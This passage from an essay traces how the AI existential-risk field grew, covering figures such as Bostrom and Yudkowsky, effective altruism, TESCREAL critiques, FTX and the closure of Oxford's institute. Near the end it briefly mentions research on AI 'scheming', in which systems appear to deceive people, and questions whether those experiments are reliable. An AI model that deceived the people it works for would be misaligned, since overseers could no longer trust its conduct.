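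Yudkowsky's case is the best evidence that standing helped an argument spread. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to Bostrom's 2014 book and to work that Yudkowsky published in 2008. His chapter appeared that year in the Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, which a scientist could cite even if they would never have cited Yudkowsky's website.

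### Better machines and well-connected organisers

Progress in AI is the strongest rival explanation. Neural networks had improved quickly since Hinton's success with images in 2012, and Google was paying large sums for companies like DeepMind. The signatories of the open letter gave this progress as their reason, writing that it made the research timely. They also cited the professional society's 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future, which Beckstead and Ord had criticised.

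Hinton's later behaviour fits this explanation well. He signed the mild letter in 2015 but became a prominent voice on existential risk only when he left Google in 2023, after language models had improved enormously. Bostrom's arguments had been in print throughout those eight years, so it seems unlikely that a philosopher's reputation persuaded him.

Progress explains why scientists became worried, but not why there was already an organised discussion for them to join. Some of that organising happened inside the field and some at Oxford. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark, but credits AI researchers with most of what followed, including a set of principles that several thousand of them signed after a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, lists one of its staff as having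 helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and write its technical agenda.

Price and Bostrom had no standing in computer science, but physicists respected them both and then helped to bring in the computer scientists. Tegmark and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, two of FLI's founders, had also founded FQXi, which held the conference on time where Price met Tallinn. Bostrom had written a paper with Tegmark in 2005.

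Effective altruism, the movement that grew up around charitable giving, brought in still more people and support after 2009. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, treat this growth as the second of three overlapping waves in the study of existential risk. The first, Bostrom's, relied on two commitments that few people share: that we should fill the universe with as much well-being as possible, and that we should use technology to become more than human. Beard and Torres think most people would find a field with those aims absurd. The third wave focuses more on global systems than on ethics.

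If they are right, Bostrom's philosophy may have put off as many people as his Oxford post attracted. But effective altruism owed much to philosophers such as Ord, Singer and Parfit. Their influence came from arguments about poverty and the future, which persuaded students to change careers, rather than from anything they said about AI.

Beard and Torres also describe a precedent in warnings about nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists issued a warning about hydrogen bombs, which led to a long series of conferences that shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which few people now remember. The physicists' warnings carried weight because some of them had built the bomb. In AI, by contrast, philosophers were writing about the danger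 before most leading scientists were willing to, and for a few years there was no more authoritative group to listen to.

### Reputation in place of evidence

Critics of the field see the same history as a warning. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's papers in her spare time. She might do all this without meeting anyone who had a good reason to disagree.

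*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses its study to criticize the AI safety community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group's outsized influence on policy. Transformer adds that the field depends on a few donors. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million to work on AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the magazine discloses.

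The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to the eugenics movement. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, eight current and former billionaires, including Musk, Tallinn and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses this history to argue that AI companies' safety policies leave out harms to Black people, because the companies focused on catastrophes when writing them and did not consult the communities affected.

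The complaint about a closed community has merit, because agreement is weaker evidence when people have not reached their views independently. Suppose ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a question like this correctly. If they judge it independently and all agree, a neutral observer should put the odds that they are right at about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power). If all ten took their view from one book, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. In 2015 many of the prominent people who were worried about AI had read the same book, advised the same centre or been at the same conference, so their number was much weaker evidence of danger than it looked.

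This doesn't show that the book is wrong. Critics of Bostrom's argument still have to say which step fails, such as the claim that one machine could gain a decisive lead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics have mostly written blog posts and opinion pieces, and hardly any scholarly work systematically opposes the case. One exception it mentions is a 2022 paper by Michael Cannon and Müller, the philosopher who had signed the open letter. Another is Thorstad's 2024 paper against the intelligence explosion. But the shortage of published objections is weak support for Bostrom, because scholars may have thought the subject was not worth their time, and few donors were paying anyone to refute his argument, which is part of what the critics complain about.

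The acronym TESCREAL explains less than Gebru and Torres claim. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether it tells us anything, and the billionaires it covers are a good reason to ask. Tallinn pays for research on preventing an AI catastrophe, while Andreessen has publicly attacked people who want to slow AI down. Because the acronym covers both men, the beliefs it names cannot explain why only one of them fears a catastrophe.

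Researchers have taken some of the criticism seriously. *Studying People to Study AI* describes how AI safety broadened in response to include work on governance and the safety of whole systems. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and let others check their claims, so that outsiders would not need to trust anyone's reputation.

The argument is now also about experiments. Transformer reports on a paper that compares recent studies of AI "scheming", in which systems appear to deceive people, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The researchers behind the comparison take the danger seriously and want better experiments. This dispute could not have happened in 2015, because there were no such experiments to criticise.

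### The exchange, the email and the institute

If the subject of AI risk had depended on the philosophers' reputations, it should have suffered when some of them lost theirs between 2022 and 2024.

The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI. Nick Beckstead ran it and William MacAskill advised it. Both were among the philosophers who had argued most carefully for caring about the far future, and they lent their standing to Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, they and their colleagues resigned from the fund. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

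In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email, but many readers thought he had not clearly rejected the claim about intelligence. The episode gave new material to critics who connected the field with eugenics.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, five years after the university welcomed a £1 million grant. The dispute therefore began before the scandals, and at least two years before FTX collapsed.

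Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the AI safety community was "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved, and that within a year policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to it for solutions. According to Transformer, applications to one training programme for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years.

It is hard to tell whether this shows that the philosophers' reputations no longer mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. Public interest in AI then grew so fast that it could have hidden a good deal of damage from FTX's failure. The damage may show in where the work is done. Transformer argues that by building its own forums, training programmes and funders, the field gave up the legitimacy it would have inherited from universities, which Price had set out to give it.

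### Who makes the case in 2026

The best-known recent warnings came from people outside academic philosophy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a critical article, picks out two publications from 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kokotajlo was once a graduate student in philosophy, but people listen to him because he worked at OpenAI. The article describes both publications as revivals of the theory that Good and Bostrom built, and objects that such warnings distract the public from companies' growing power.

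The heads of AI companies also warn about their own products. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", because they then promise that they are the right people to build the technology safely. An academic who raised the subject in 2012 risked looking foolish, while people have reason to doubt a chief executive who raises it in 2026, however expert he is, because he has something to sell.

Philosophers still take part, but less often to raise the alarm. Chalmers's 2026 interview with Hayes was mainly about consciousness. Others examine the arguments, as Thorstad does, or study the ethics of machines. A philosopher on a university salary could be useful to a public that distrusts AI companies, since she has no shares in them. But some philosophers now work for those companies. Amanda Askell, who has a philosophy doctorate from New York University, helps decide how Anthropic's model Claude should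 behave.
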